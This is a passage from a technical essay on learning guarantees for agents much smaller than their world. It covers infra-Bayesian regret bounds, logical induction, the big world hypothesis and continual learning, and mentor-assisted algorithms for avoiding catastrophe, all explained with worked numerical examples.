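Appel and Kosoy turn this idea into a theory of regret. Each hypothesis guarantees a reward per round, which is the most the agent can expect to earn in the worst case the hypothesis allows. Regret after T rounds is T times this guaranteed reward, minus the agent's expected total reward. A low-regret agent must do about as well as the guarantee of every true hypothesis, even if nature changes its behaviour from round to round in response to the agent's past actions. Their example is a self-driving car. Physics and common habits predict much of the traffic, and a set of possibilities can cover the quirks of individual drivers.

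Their learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis controls a bettor with some initial wealth, and the method sets the market odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds stray outside its set, its bettor makes a profit on average. That bettor can't own more than the total wealth, so the odds can't stray too far for too long. For a million hypotheses, the total error (measured by squared Hellinger distance, at most 1 per round) stays below about 19 with 99% probability, after any number of rounds.

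The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the odds overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, and the action really earns 0.8. Odds that predict 0.9 are consistent with the hypothesis, so its bettor would never correct them. The pessimistic bettor's bets limit such overestimates.

From this, Appel and Kosoy derive regret bounds that grow like √T in two cases. One is a version of the linear bandit. The other is a world with S states and A actions, in which the agent plays T episodes of H steps. Each hypothesis there allows a set of possible results for every action. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, regret is at most on the order of H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, at the same reward scale, was H·(SAT²)^(1/3).

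The new bound grows more slowly with time, but the older one is smaller until T reaches about S⁷·A. That is 10⁸ episodes with ten states and ten actions, and 10²² with a thousand states and ten actions. In a large world, the improvement therefore matters mostly in the limit, beyond any realistic amount of experience. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve √T.

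Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, because at least one hypothesis must still be true. A designer can always meet this requirement by adding the hypothesis that anything might happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward, a minimum that every agent meets. A useful guarantee needs a true hypothesis that rules out enough possibilities to guarantee a better reward.

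### How much does the worst case rule out?

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi asks how tight the hypotheses have to be. In one example, the world shows a 0 or a 1 every turn, and each 1 gives the agent a loss of 10. The agent can also take a pointless action, which adds a loss of 1 and has no other effect. Suppose an agent takes the pointless action for as long as the observations follow the square-free pattern, which has a 0 on every turn whose number is divisible by a perfect square greater than 1, such as 4 or 9, and a 1 on all other turns.

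A classical learner whose hypotheses are all worlds with finitely many states can have this flaw and still have low regret, because the pattern is so improbable under each hypothesis that the flaw adds almost nothing to its expected regret. If the real world follows the pattern, the learner loses 1 per turn forever.

An infra-Bayesian learner can use a looser hypothesis, that every fourth and every ninth turn shows a 0 and anything can happen on the others. The pattern fits this hypothesis. In the hypothesis's worst case for a sensible agent, two thirds of all turns show a 1, compared with about 61% in the pattern. If the world follows the pattern instead, a sensible agent scores about 0.59 more per turn than in that worst case, but a flawed agent loses 1 per turn to its flaw. The flaw therefore makes the worst case worse by about 0.41 per turn, so an agent with low regret cannot have it.

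But if the agent knows only that every fourth turn shows a 0, the worst case has a 1 on 75% of turns. A hostile world would then have to give up 1.42 per turn to exploit a flaw worth 1. The flaw no longer affects the worst case, so the regret bound permits it. So a true hypothesis can be too loose to rule out even obviously stupid behaviour.

The general reason is that the bound only requires the agent to do about as well as the worst case. If the world is more favorable than any of the agent's hypotheses requires, the agent can lose the extra reward and still satisfy the bound. Matolcsi gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It then finds a coin in its pocket, which none of its hypotheses can explain. From then on, it can touch the stove again without violating the guarantee.

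One proposed remedy is a hypothesis that everything unrelated to the stove causes an average loss of at most c. Matolcsi replies that the average must be taken over a specified time frame. A rule such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100" fails in a world where good and bad streaks keep getting longer. An average over the agent's whole life would depend on how heavily the agent discounts the future, and the agent might then not learn whether the rule is true. Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical theory but probably still needs a very broad set of detailed hypotheses.

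Kosoy answers that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, and that early chemists also looked foolish. Matolcsi objects that this agent had already learned about the stove, and that a change in the weather should not undo what it learned. Kosoy agrees that the regret bound alone does not rule out touching the stove, but argues that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it look worthwhile. Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would prevent this, but withdrew the first attempt because two hypotheses can be true at once and call for different policies. The tentative conclusion was that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never rule out a hidden benefit.

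This leaves the agent in much the same position as the robot at the cliff, and infra-Bayesianism is not claimed to deal with traps. Kosoy is more optimistic about finding a suitable set of hypotheses. Kosoy takes the success of simple deep-learning algorithms in many different domains as a sign that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with. That success is evidence that such a prior exists, but nobody has written one down or proved a guarantee for it.

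### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems without states. In their main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to its world being risky and instead prepares for the worse case.

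When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that thought only 1% of worlds were risky. But a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, compared with 1.5% for the Bayesian agent, but its median regret was 39.6 instead of 0.4, equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times instead of once.

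So the experiment shows an advantage over a badly wrong prior, but a large loss in safe worlds. A less drastic change would also have helped the Bayesian agent. The reported figures imply that the higher-reward arm loses 9.6 per pull in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm has the higher reward, it should therefore avoid that arm whenever it thinks the probability of being in a risky world is above 4%. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret is still linear, and that scaling the method to large sets of hypotheses or to neural networks is an open problem.

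### Beliefs about what the agent has not worked out

An agent that knows the true laws of its world may still be unable to calculate what they imply. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it, because a Bayesian is supposed to know all the consequences of its beliefs. The agent can't solve this by starting with a computable prior over mathematical claims and updating it on whatever it proves. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so the prior contains no correct hypothesis. As the agent proves more theorems, its beliefs can swing back and forth, like those of the learner with the fair coin.

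Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2016 called logical induction, which also resembles a market. Each mathematical claim has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the agent's probability for it, and traders buy and sell claims as proofs come in. No trader with an efficient strategy may be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the agent can't yet calculate some distant digits of π. If it kept pricing the claim "this digit is 7" at 0.3 for these digits, and only a tenth of them were 7s, a trader could sell the claim every time and get steadily richer. The prices must therefore approach 0.1.

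This guarantee applies only in the limit. If a market meets the requirement, we could replace all its prices for the first billion days with 50% and it would still meet the requirement, because each trader can gain only a finite amount in those days. The requirement therefore doesn't ensure that the agent's beliefs are good on any given day. An algorithm that meets the requirement exists, but it is far too slow to use.

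Appel and Kosoy designed a market partly inspired by logical induction. To get a finite-time guarantee, they limit it to a finite list of bettors with known starting wealth, which lets them calculate how much error the bettors can tolerate before one of them would own all the wealth. They also have to assume that one of the bettors' hypotheses is true.

### Does a learner need to simulate the world?

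All these repairs respond to the claim that a small agent cannot contain a true model of a large world. A commenter on Gelb's essay questions whether this matters. A learner can sometimes identify the true rule without being able to simulate it. Suppose someone labels every network by the same rule, and the learner knows that the label is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group in which no two points are connected. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate either number for large networks. But the learner can ask for the label of a network of ten points that are all connected to each other. If the label is 10, the first rule is correct, and if it is 1, the second is.

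Someone in the same discussion replied that this is true but mostly immaterial. Outside contrived examples, a set of hypotheses is rarely feasible to learn if the hypotheses are infeasible to evaluate. It is even less plausible that people could in practice write down a set that an agent could feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the universe.

Another limit of the example is that the learner can identify a rule without being able to use it. It knows which rule is correct but still can't calculate the label of the next large network, just as an agent could know the laws of physics and be unable to work out what they imply for tomorrow.

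A more practical form of the objection is that an agent rarely needs the whole truth. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without any model of the weather, the building or the people who open its windows. It works because its designers chose the one quantity that matters and it can correct every error within minutes, at the next reading. Small agents can do well in large worlds in the same way, and the bounds for experts and for infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe some of the conditions under which they do.

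Those conditions are hardest to meet where errors are rare, serious or slow to show. The plant controller also had a simple model that predicted almost everything it saw. Its designers could have protected it by adding one rule about the valve, but only if they had known that the valve was the exception. Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI can teach something about agents that reason in an approximately Bayesian way with approximately good hypotheses. They doubt that better approximations alone will produce a theory of embedded agents, because such agents also have to reason about themselves and about consequences they have not worked out.

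## Should a learner in a much bigger world converge at all?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent much smaller than its world should never converge, whereas most guarantees discussed so far treat convergence as the goal. A thermostat likewise never settles on one level of heating, because the weather keeps changing and it has no room to store a forecast.

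### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named the idea that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment (as quoted in Abel and Herrmann's *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, 2025). Amii (2023), a Canadian research institute, wrote in its summary of an earlier talk by Javed that such an agent therefore cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data.

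Limited memory is a different problem from slow learning. Q-learning's table converges to the right values because it has room for all of them. If an agent doesn't have enough room, even unlimited experience will at best lead it to the closest approximation it can store, which may be poor.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that faster computers would not solve this because the world contains other agents. Javed points out that the two largest AI systems could not model each other, because they would be equally complex. More computing power would enlarge both, so neither would become able to model the other. Better hardware also brings better sensors, which give an agent more to explain.

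Javed and Sutton also describe the opposing view that a large enough model can represent a simple solution that stays good forever. Addition has such a solution, since a program that has learned to add has nothing left to learn about it. The hypothesis concerns many problems but not all, so each view can be right about different problems. But a designer has to know which kind of problem an agent faces. According to Amii, Javed showed that algorithms that work well for models with parameters to spare can fail when the world is too big for the agent.

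### Tracking a signal

Suppose a signal alternates forever between 1,000 steps of 0 and 1,000 steps of 1, starting with 0. A learner can store only one number, its prediction of the next value. If it can never change that number, the best choice is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25.

Another learner moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each value it sees. Right after a switch, its prediction is off by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The squared errors add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, over the 1,000 steps, so the mean squared error is about 0.005. Sutton, Koop and Silver called this kind of learning "tracking" in 2007.

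A learner whose step sizes meet the conditions of the Q-learning theorem ends up with an error nearly 50 times as large as the tracker's, because it converges as the theorem guarantees. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its prediction converges to 0.5. After a million steps, a stretch of 1,000 equal values moves the prediction by only about 0.0005.

Noisy observations make tracking less accurate because the tracker follows some of the noise. Adding random noise with a variance of 1 to every value raises the tracker's error in predicting the underlying signal from 0.005 to about 0.058. Reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.03 lowers the error to 0.032. A learner that copies the latest observation has an error of about 1, four times the error of always predicting 0.5. If the signal never switched, the tracker with a step of 0.1 would still have an error of 0.053 indefinitely, while the error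 of a learner that averaged all its observations would shrink to zero. Convergence is therefore the better goal if the right answer stays the same and the learner can represent it.

The switching signal follows a fixed rule, so the tracker has to keep changing only because it is small. A larger learner could count the steps, predict every switch and have nothing left to learn. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that forecasts electricity prices in a market with two recurring seasons. A large neural network learns both patterns and converges. A small one that can hold only one pattern does best by relearning each pattern when its season arrives.

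### When has an agent stopped learning?

The larger learner's counter also changes at every step, so we need a reason not to call counting learning. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) draw the distinction relative to a basis, a set of fixed behaviours chosen by the designer, such as all the policies a particular neural network can express with different weights. An agent learns by switching between members of the basis as its history grows. It stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member forever. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

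One experiment illustrates this with ten grid worlds that share the same positions but have different walls and rewards. At each step, the active world has a one in a thousand chance of changing, and the agent is not told when it does. One Q-learner used a constant step size of 0.1, and another shrank its step size to zero. Both took a random action 15% of the time. Averaged over 250 runs, the constant-step learner earned more reward, although its step sizes violate the conditions of the convergence theorem.

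Under this definition, whether the tracker keeps learning depends on the basis. It never stops learning if the basis contains only constant predictions, but if the basis contains the rule "move a tenth of the way", the tracker has followed one fixed behaviour from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, any problem that counts as continual under one basis does not under some other. They argue that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, because designers can build only certain networks and use only certain learning rules.

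The choice also determines what a guarantee covers. A theorem may be about the agent's final policy, which is one member of the basis, or about its learning rule, which governs the whole process and can stay the same while the weights keep changing. Abel and colleagues prove that no program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will settle, so a designer cannot count on being able to check.

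### Deciding what to forget

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's capacity as a limit on how much information its internal state may contain about everything it has observed. The paper splits the agent's prediction error into forgetting, the loss of useful information the agent used to have, and implasticity, the failure to take in useful new information. An agent with limited capacity often has to accept more of one to reduce the other.

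Suppose a learner answers a million different yes/no questions whose answers never change. It sees the right answer after each attempt but can store only 1,000 answers. If the questions come in random order, it can memorize any 1,000 answers, guess the rest and stop learning. It is then right 50.05% of the time, and replacing old answers with new ones would not help. But if the questions come in runs of 100,000, and each run draws from a single group of 1,000 questions, the learner should replace its stored answers whenever the group changes. It then makes about 500 mistakes per run and is right 99.5% of the time, while a learner that never updates its memory still averages 50.05%.

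A small agent in a big world therefore does not always need to keep learning. The 2024 paper accepts that the best policy may converge when all of the past is equally informative about the future, as with the questions in random order, but argues that such environments do not reflect reality. That seems right for much of everyday life, where the people and tasks that matter today will probably matter tomorrow, but it has to be checked for each problem and does not follow from the size of the world.

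Kumar and colleagues use a long-run average as the objective in both papers. Like other asymptotic standards, it ignores a bad start of any finite length. In the 2023 paper, they argue that this matters less when the world keeps changing. In their example, the agent tosses one of two coins at each step to find out which lands heads more often, and either coin may be replaced at any time. A slow learner loses reward after every replacement, so the long-run average reflects how fast it learns.

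Kumar and colleagues note that forgetting something that will never be needed again does no harm. But information that an agent needs once in a million steps also adds very little to its average reward, unless the reward reflects unusually high stakes. The best small agent by that measure may drop a safety rule to make room for something it uses every day. It could pass a test of the rule today and fail the same test next year, without any fault in its learning.

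### An agent inside a universal computer

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of its environment, so better hardware cannot remove every limit on its memory and computing power. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Suitable patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so a pattern can be an agent. However large the agent is, it occupies a finite part of an infinite world, and there are behaviours it cannot produce.

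This makes every agent smaller than its world, but doesn't give it a reason to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues supply a reason with a goal they call interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions, minus the length of the shortest program that produces them when given the agent's past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because both programs are short. One that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, since its past doesn't help predict its future. The score is high when the agent's future behaviour is complicated but can be predicted from its past.

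They prove that an agent's maximum interactivity is at most about equal to its capacity and at least a fixed fraction of it. They also openly speculate that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting. A music box is a problem for this idea. If it repeats a random 1,000-bit tune, its next 1,000 bits take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but almost none once the tune has played. Its interactivity is therefore nearly 1,000 bits, although it learns nothing in the ordinary sense.

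No program can compute these lengths in general, so the practical version uses prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future behaviour, and its score is the error of a frozen copy of its predictor minus the error of the predictor that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent seeking to maximize this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Part of the result follows from the definition, because a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy, so the score is zero. The theorem applies only to agents that seek to maximize interactivity. An agent rewarded for something ordinary, such as keeping one cell white, might still find a permanent solution.

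In their experiment, the agent had no outside world. At each step it produced a list of 1,000 numbers, and it saw only its own previous output. Some agents used deep linear networks, whose layers only form weighted sums. Others used nonlinear networks, which also set negative values to zero between layers and can represent far more functions. The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. Adding layers raised their interactivity a lot, and widening the layers raised it a little. The nonlinear networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure.

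So a network that can represent more functions is not necessarily better at continuing to learn. This fits other work on loss of plasticity, the tendency of neural networks to get worse at learning new things during long training. But the experiment has no outside world, so it provides little evidence on whether real tasks require endless learning.

### What frozen models show

Large language models are the most obvious evidence for the opposing view, that a fixed solution can stay good for a long time. Their weights don't change while people use them, yet in 2026 they write software, prove mathematical theorems and answer questions in most fields.

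Sutton and Javed answered this objection in the Sequoia Capital interview. They have an interest in the answer because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but estimates, without offering a measurement, that the skilled use of language is only 20% or a quarter of intelligence. They argue that the internet holds a tiny part of the world and that artificially generated training data cannot fill the gap. A small program that simulates a robot will miss the friction and wear in the robot's motors, and no program can supply what another person is thinking.

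The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers keep comparing the simulation with real roads and fixing it, so people are doing the continual learning that the system lacks. Similarly, each language model is fixed, but developers regularly replace it with a newer one, so the series of models tracks the world.

A frozen model can also adapt during use, because it responds to its context, including notes it has saved. Javed accepts this but insists that the weights must be able to change too, and Sutton adds that training the weights created the model's concepts. Javed compares this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

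Whether a frozen model with notes has stopped learning depends on the basis, as it does for the tracker. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes an agent as a fixed system with a changing retained state, which can contain data, programs and even learned parameters. The tracker fits this description, since its rule is fixed and only its stored number changes. Much of what frozen models do depends on a state that changes, so their success doesn't show that a fixed behaviour is enough. It also doesn't show that their weights have to change.

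It does show that one set of weights can stay useful across a very wide range of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the hypothesis. More modest versions are still tenable, because a fixed model can be very good and still be worse than a model of the same size that keeps learning. The growth of language models is compatible with both views. Kumar and colleagues define a big world partly by its lack of diminishing returns. For example, ten times the capacity might always cut the error to a tenth. They took the idea from language models, whose errors keep falling in a similar way as computing power grows. If that pattern holds, there is always more to learn, but each larger frozen model is also better than the last.

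A direct test would compare a frozen model with a continually updated one of the same size over years of use. Javed says the coding company Cursor updates some of its models with data from many users, but he considers this inefficient for someone who wants to teach a model something specific. Updating a whole model on one example at a time damages what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved by giving each weight its own learned step size and regularly adding new random units to the network. According to Javed, developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods.

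### Test results with an expiry date

If the best agents for a problem never stop changing, guarantees about the policy an agent converges to don't apply to them. A designer can force an agent to converge so that the guarantees apply, but that agent will be worse, like the one that settles on 0.5.

A convergence guarantee can also not matter if the world changes before the agent converges. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studies agents whose behaviour depends on what people reward. In an unchanging environment, their expected regret falls in proportion to c/t, where t is the number of generations and c doubles if the number of situations of each kind doubles. In one example, c is 102 and the learned policy overtakes the best fixed linear policy after about 1,260 generations. If people changed what they reward every 1,000 generations and the agents had to start over each time, the learned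 policy would never overtake the fixed one.

Tests of a changing agent have a similar problem. Suppose an inspector examines the tracker after a long run of zeros and finds its prediction below 0.05. If the signal then switches to 1, the prediction can pass 0.5 on the seventh step. The inspector can therefore certify that the prediction will stay below 0.5 for only six steps if the signal can take any value between 0 and 1.

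A smaller step size would make the certificate last longer. With a step size of 0.001, it would be valid for 641 steps, but the learner would respond so slowly to the switching signal that its mean squared error would be 0.23, almost as high as the best constant's 0.25. Freezing the tracker after the inspection would make the certificate permanent but raise the error to about 0.5, because the prediction would be wrong half the time. The faster an agent adapts, the sooner a test of its current behaviour stops being valid. The problem is harder for a neural network, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, so a limit on the step size doesn't directly determine how long a certificate stays valid.

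Some guarantees hold even for a learner that never stops learning, because they concern the learning rule. If the tracker starts between 0 and 1 and sees only values in that range, its prediction stays in that range. Its total squared error on the 0/1 signal is also at most about 5.3 for each stretch between switches, even if an opponent chooses when the signal switches. This error bound is a finite-time guarantee for a learner that never converges. It is useful when switches are rare but worthless when they come every few steps.

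Regret against a changing benchmark extends the same idea to other problems. The earlier bound for following expert advice limited excess loss to 186 over 10,000 rounds, relative to the single best of 1,000 experts. A learner can instead treat every schedule of experts as an expert. There are about 10^60 schedules with nine changes, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so it rises to 830, or 0.08 per round. Efficient methods come close to this without listing the schedules. If the best expert changes every ten rounds, however, the bound is about 7,100 out of a possible 10,000, which guarantees very little.

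A small agent can also have a performance guarantee relative to an agent of unlimited size. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou proved such a guarantee in 2022 for a version of Q-learning that explores optimistically. As Abel and Herrmann summarize it, the small agent's shortfall relative to the best unlimited agent has a limit that depends on the small agent's size and the complexity of the environment. The guarantee does not require the agent to represent the whole world. But more experience cannot remove a shortfall caused by the agent's size, and in a world orders of magnitude larger than the agent, that shortfall could be most of the reward.

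## Can an agent avoid catastrophe by asking for help instead of exploring?

A regret bound adds up an agent's losses over time, so a low average can still include one enormous loss, which matters a great deal if a single error is fatal. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, it would need a risk of no more than about one in a million per step.

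Theorists normally count regret that grows like √T as a success, but it is too much for an agent that must avoid catastrophe. Suppose the risks of catastrophe an agent takes in its first T steps add up to √T. After 10,000 steps they total 100, an average of 1% per step, and the chance of survival is at most e^−100. After a million steps the average has fallen to 0.1%, but the total has risen to 1,000, so the chance of survival is at most e^−1000.

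An agent that explores thoroughly on its own eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to destroy itself. It may be able to learn the same things from a mentor, a trusted human or policy that it can ask to choose an action. The mentor could be a surgeon for a surgical robot, or a backup driver for a self-driving car. The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. An agent that asks at every step adds nothing to what the mentor can already do, so the designers also want the share of steps on which it asks to shrink towards zero.

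### Multiplying chances instead of adding rewards

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of rewards with a product. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Its payoff is the probability that the chosen action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, so if the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent 95%, regret is 0.04.

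This regret can never exceed 1, so even an agent that dies immediately has sublinear regret. A useful guarantee must therefore make total regret, not just the average per step, shrink to zero as the task length T grows. The agent knows T in advance, and it has to be more careful from the first step when T is larger, because continuing the task doesn't undo the risks it has already taken.

The guarantee makes the agent only as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per step survives a million steps with probability 37%, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

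### Acting only where the mentor might act

If an agent doesn't know whether going left leads to lasting reward or lasting misery, it can find out by watching a careful mentor go left once. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) used this idea to prove a regret bound for worlds with traps. Kosoy assumes that the world has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs a possible world with a possible mentor policy.

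The mentor must never take an action that lowers the long-run reward still available, and in every state it must have a probability of more than some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. A mentor can meet these conditions and still perform quite poorly. In a casino without traps, a mentor who pulls arms at random meets both, but an agent that always deferred to this mentor would have linear regret.

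The agent works as follows.

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on its list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the present state. If so, it acts. If not, it lets the mentor choose.
3. It updates its beliefs on what it observes, including the mentor's choices, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

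Since the mentor never enters a trap, any action the mentor might take is safe, even if the agent hasn't seen the mentor take it in the same state. In the discussion below *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy explains that the agent uses its hypotheses to generalize from the mentor's past choices, so the bound depends on the number of hypotheses instead of the number of states. Questions become rare because the agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree about the mentor, and the answers tend to rule some of them out.

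As a share of the maximum reward, regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of questions grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead therefore has a tenth of the regret and asks ten times as many questions. The bound is explicit, but its constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the factor in front of (1 − γ)^(1/4) is at least 3,000, even without another constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound is then informative only for horizons of about 10^14 steps or more, which is three million years at one action per second.

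Kosoy (2017) admits in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the conditions on the mentor are unrealistic for humans. These conditions imply that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe, so the theorem does not cover an AI system meant to prevent catastrophes that people can't. One proof assumes that every state can be reached from the starting state, which still allows traps that the agent can enter but not leave. Michael Cohen, a commenter on the essay, suspected that this assumption limited the result to ergodic worlds, but ergodicity also requires that the agent can return from every state.

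### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for all computable environments, which no finite list can cover. Their agent, Mentee, has one prior over these environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both priors must include the truth and have finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn.

At each step, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor if the mentor acts for the next m steps, for every m. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it does whatever maximizes its expected discounted reward. For an ordinary slot machine, the expected information from one more pull falls in proportion to 1/n after n pulls, so an agent soon has little reason to ask for help with it.

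Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero, for the same reason that Inq's exploration dies out. They also prove that, if Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. By then Mentee correctly predicts the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it would switch if the mentor's were better.

However, the theorem has the same loophole as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with its mentor only from Mentee's current position, so it still holds if Mentee has fallen into a trap. Cohen and colleagues accept that Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe overall. It never explores on its own, but it may generalize badly and get itself destroyed while pursuing reward.

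They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10×10 grid with reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful even if all it knows is how to avoid traps, at least if it always avoids them.

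*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also tries to make the agent safe while it pursues reward. The agent is pessimistic across its models of the world, so it gives weight to bad possibilities it can't rule out. In some of the cliff robot's models, stepping over the edge leads to disaster. Nobody has ever stepped over it, so no observation counts against those models, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot stays on the path.

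According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), an agent with this design earns reward that becomes competitive with its mentor's in the limit, but the result gives no rate of convergence. The safety bound applies to unprecedented events but weakens as the true environment gets more complex.

### How often must an agent ask?

All these agents need the truth to be among their hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues use no model of the world and instead assume what they call local generalization. Suppose the mentor would take some action for one input. Taking that action for another input at distance r then adds a risk of at most L·r compared with what the mentor would do there, where L is a fixed number. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life we see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

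They first prove that this assumption is not enough. If the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps, there are worlds in which the mentor is certain to survive but the agent's chance of survival tends to zero as the task gets longer. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

As an example of their construction, suppose an agent with a million steps asks only 1,000 questions. Its inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and L = 1. This range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip determines which of two actions is safe in each one. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A question in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 of them. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, and its chance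 of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof needs the number of sections to grow faster than the number of questions but slower than the number of steps. With 1,000 sections, 1,000 questions could cover them all. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong at every step would survive with a probability of about 78%, because local generalization would keep the risk from each mistake so low.

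The construction also needs a mentor whose choices follow no pattern across sections. Suppose instead that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is learnable in the usual sense. One standard measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of two actions. The policies "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them brakes for a far obstacle but not for a near one. Plaut and colleagues assume either a finite VC dimension and inputs that aren't too concentrated on a few points, or a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best learner.

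Under either condition, they prove that a simple algorithm has regret and a rate of asking that both go to zero.

1. The agent treats a finite set of policies that approximates the class as experts, and gives each a weight.
2. At random steps, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
3. At other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
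4. If the present input is too far from every recorded input for which the mentor chose that action, the agent asks and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the action.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. If each input is a single number, then over T steps the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes, each with a risk of about T^(−2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. In a task of a million steps, that is 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. The agent asks about T^(5/6) questions, which is 100,000, or one every ten steps. In a longer task, the agent makes more mistakes, but the total risk is lower because the risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows.

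### From staying alive to earning reward

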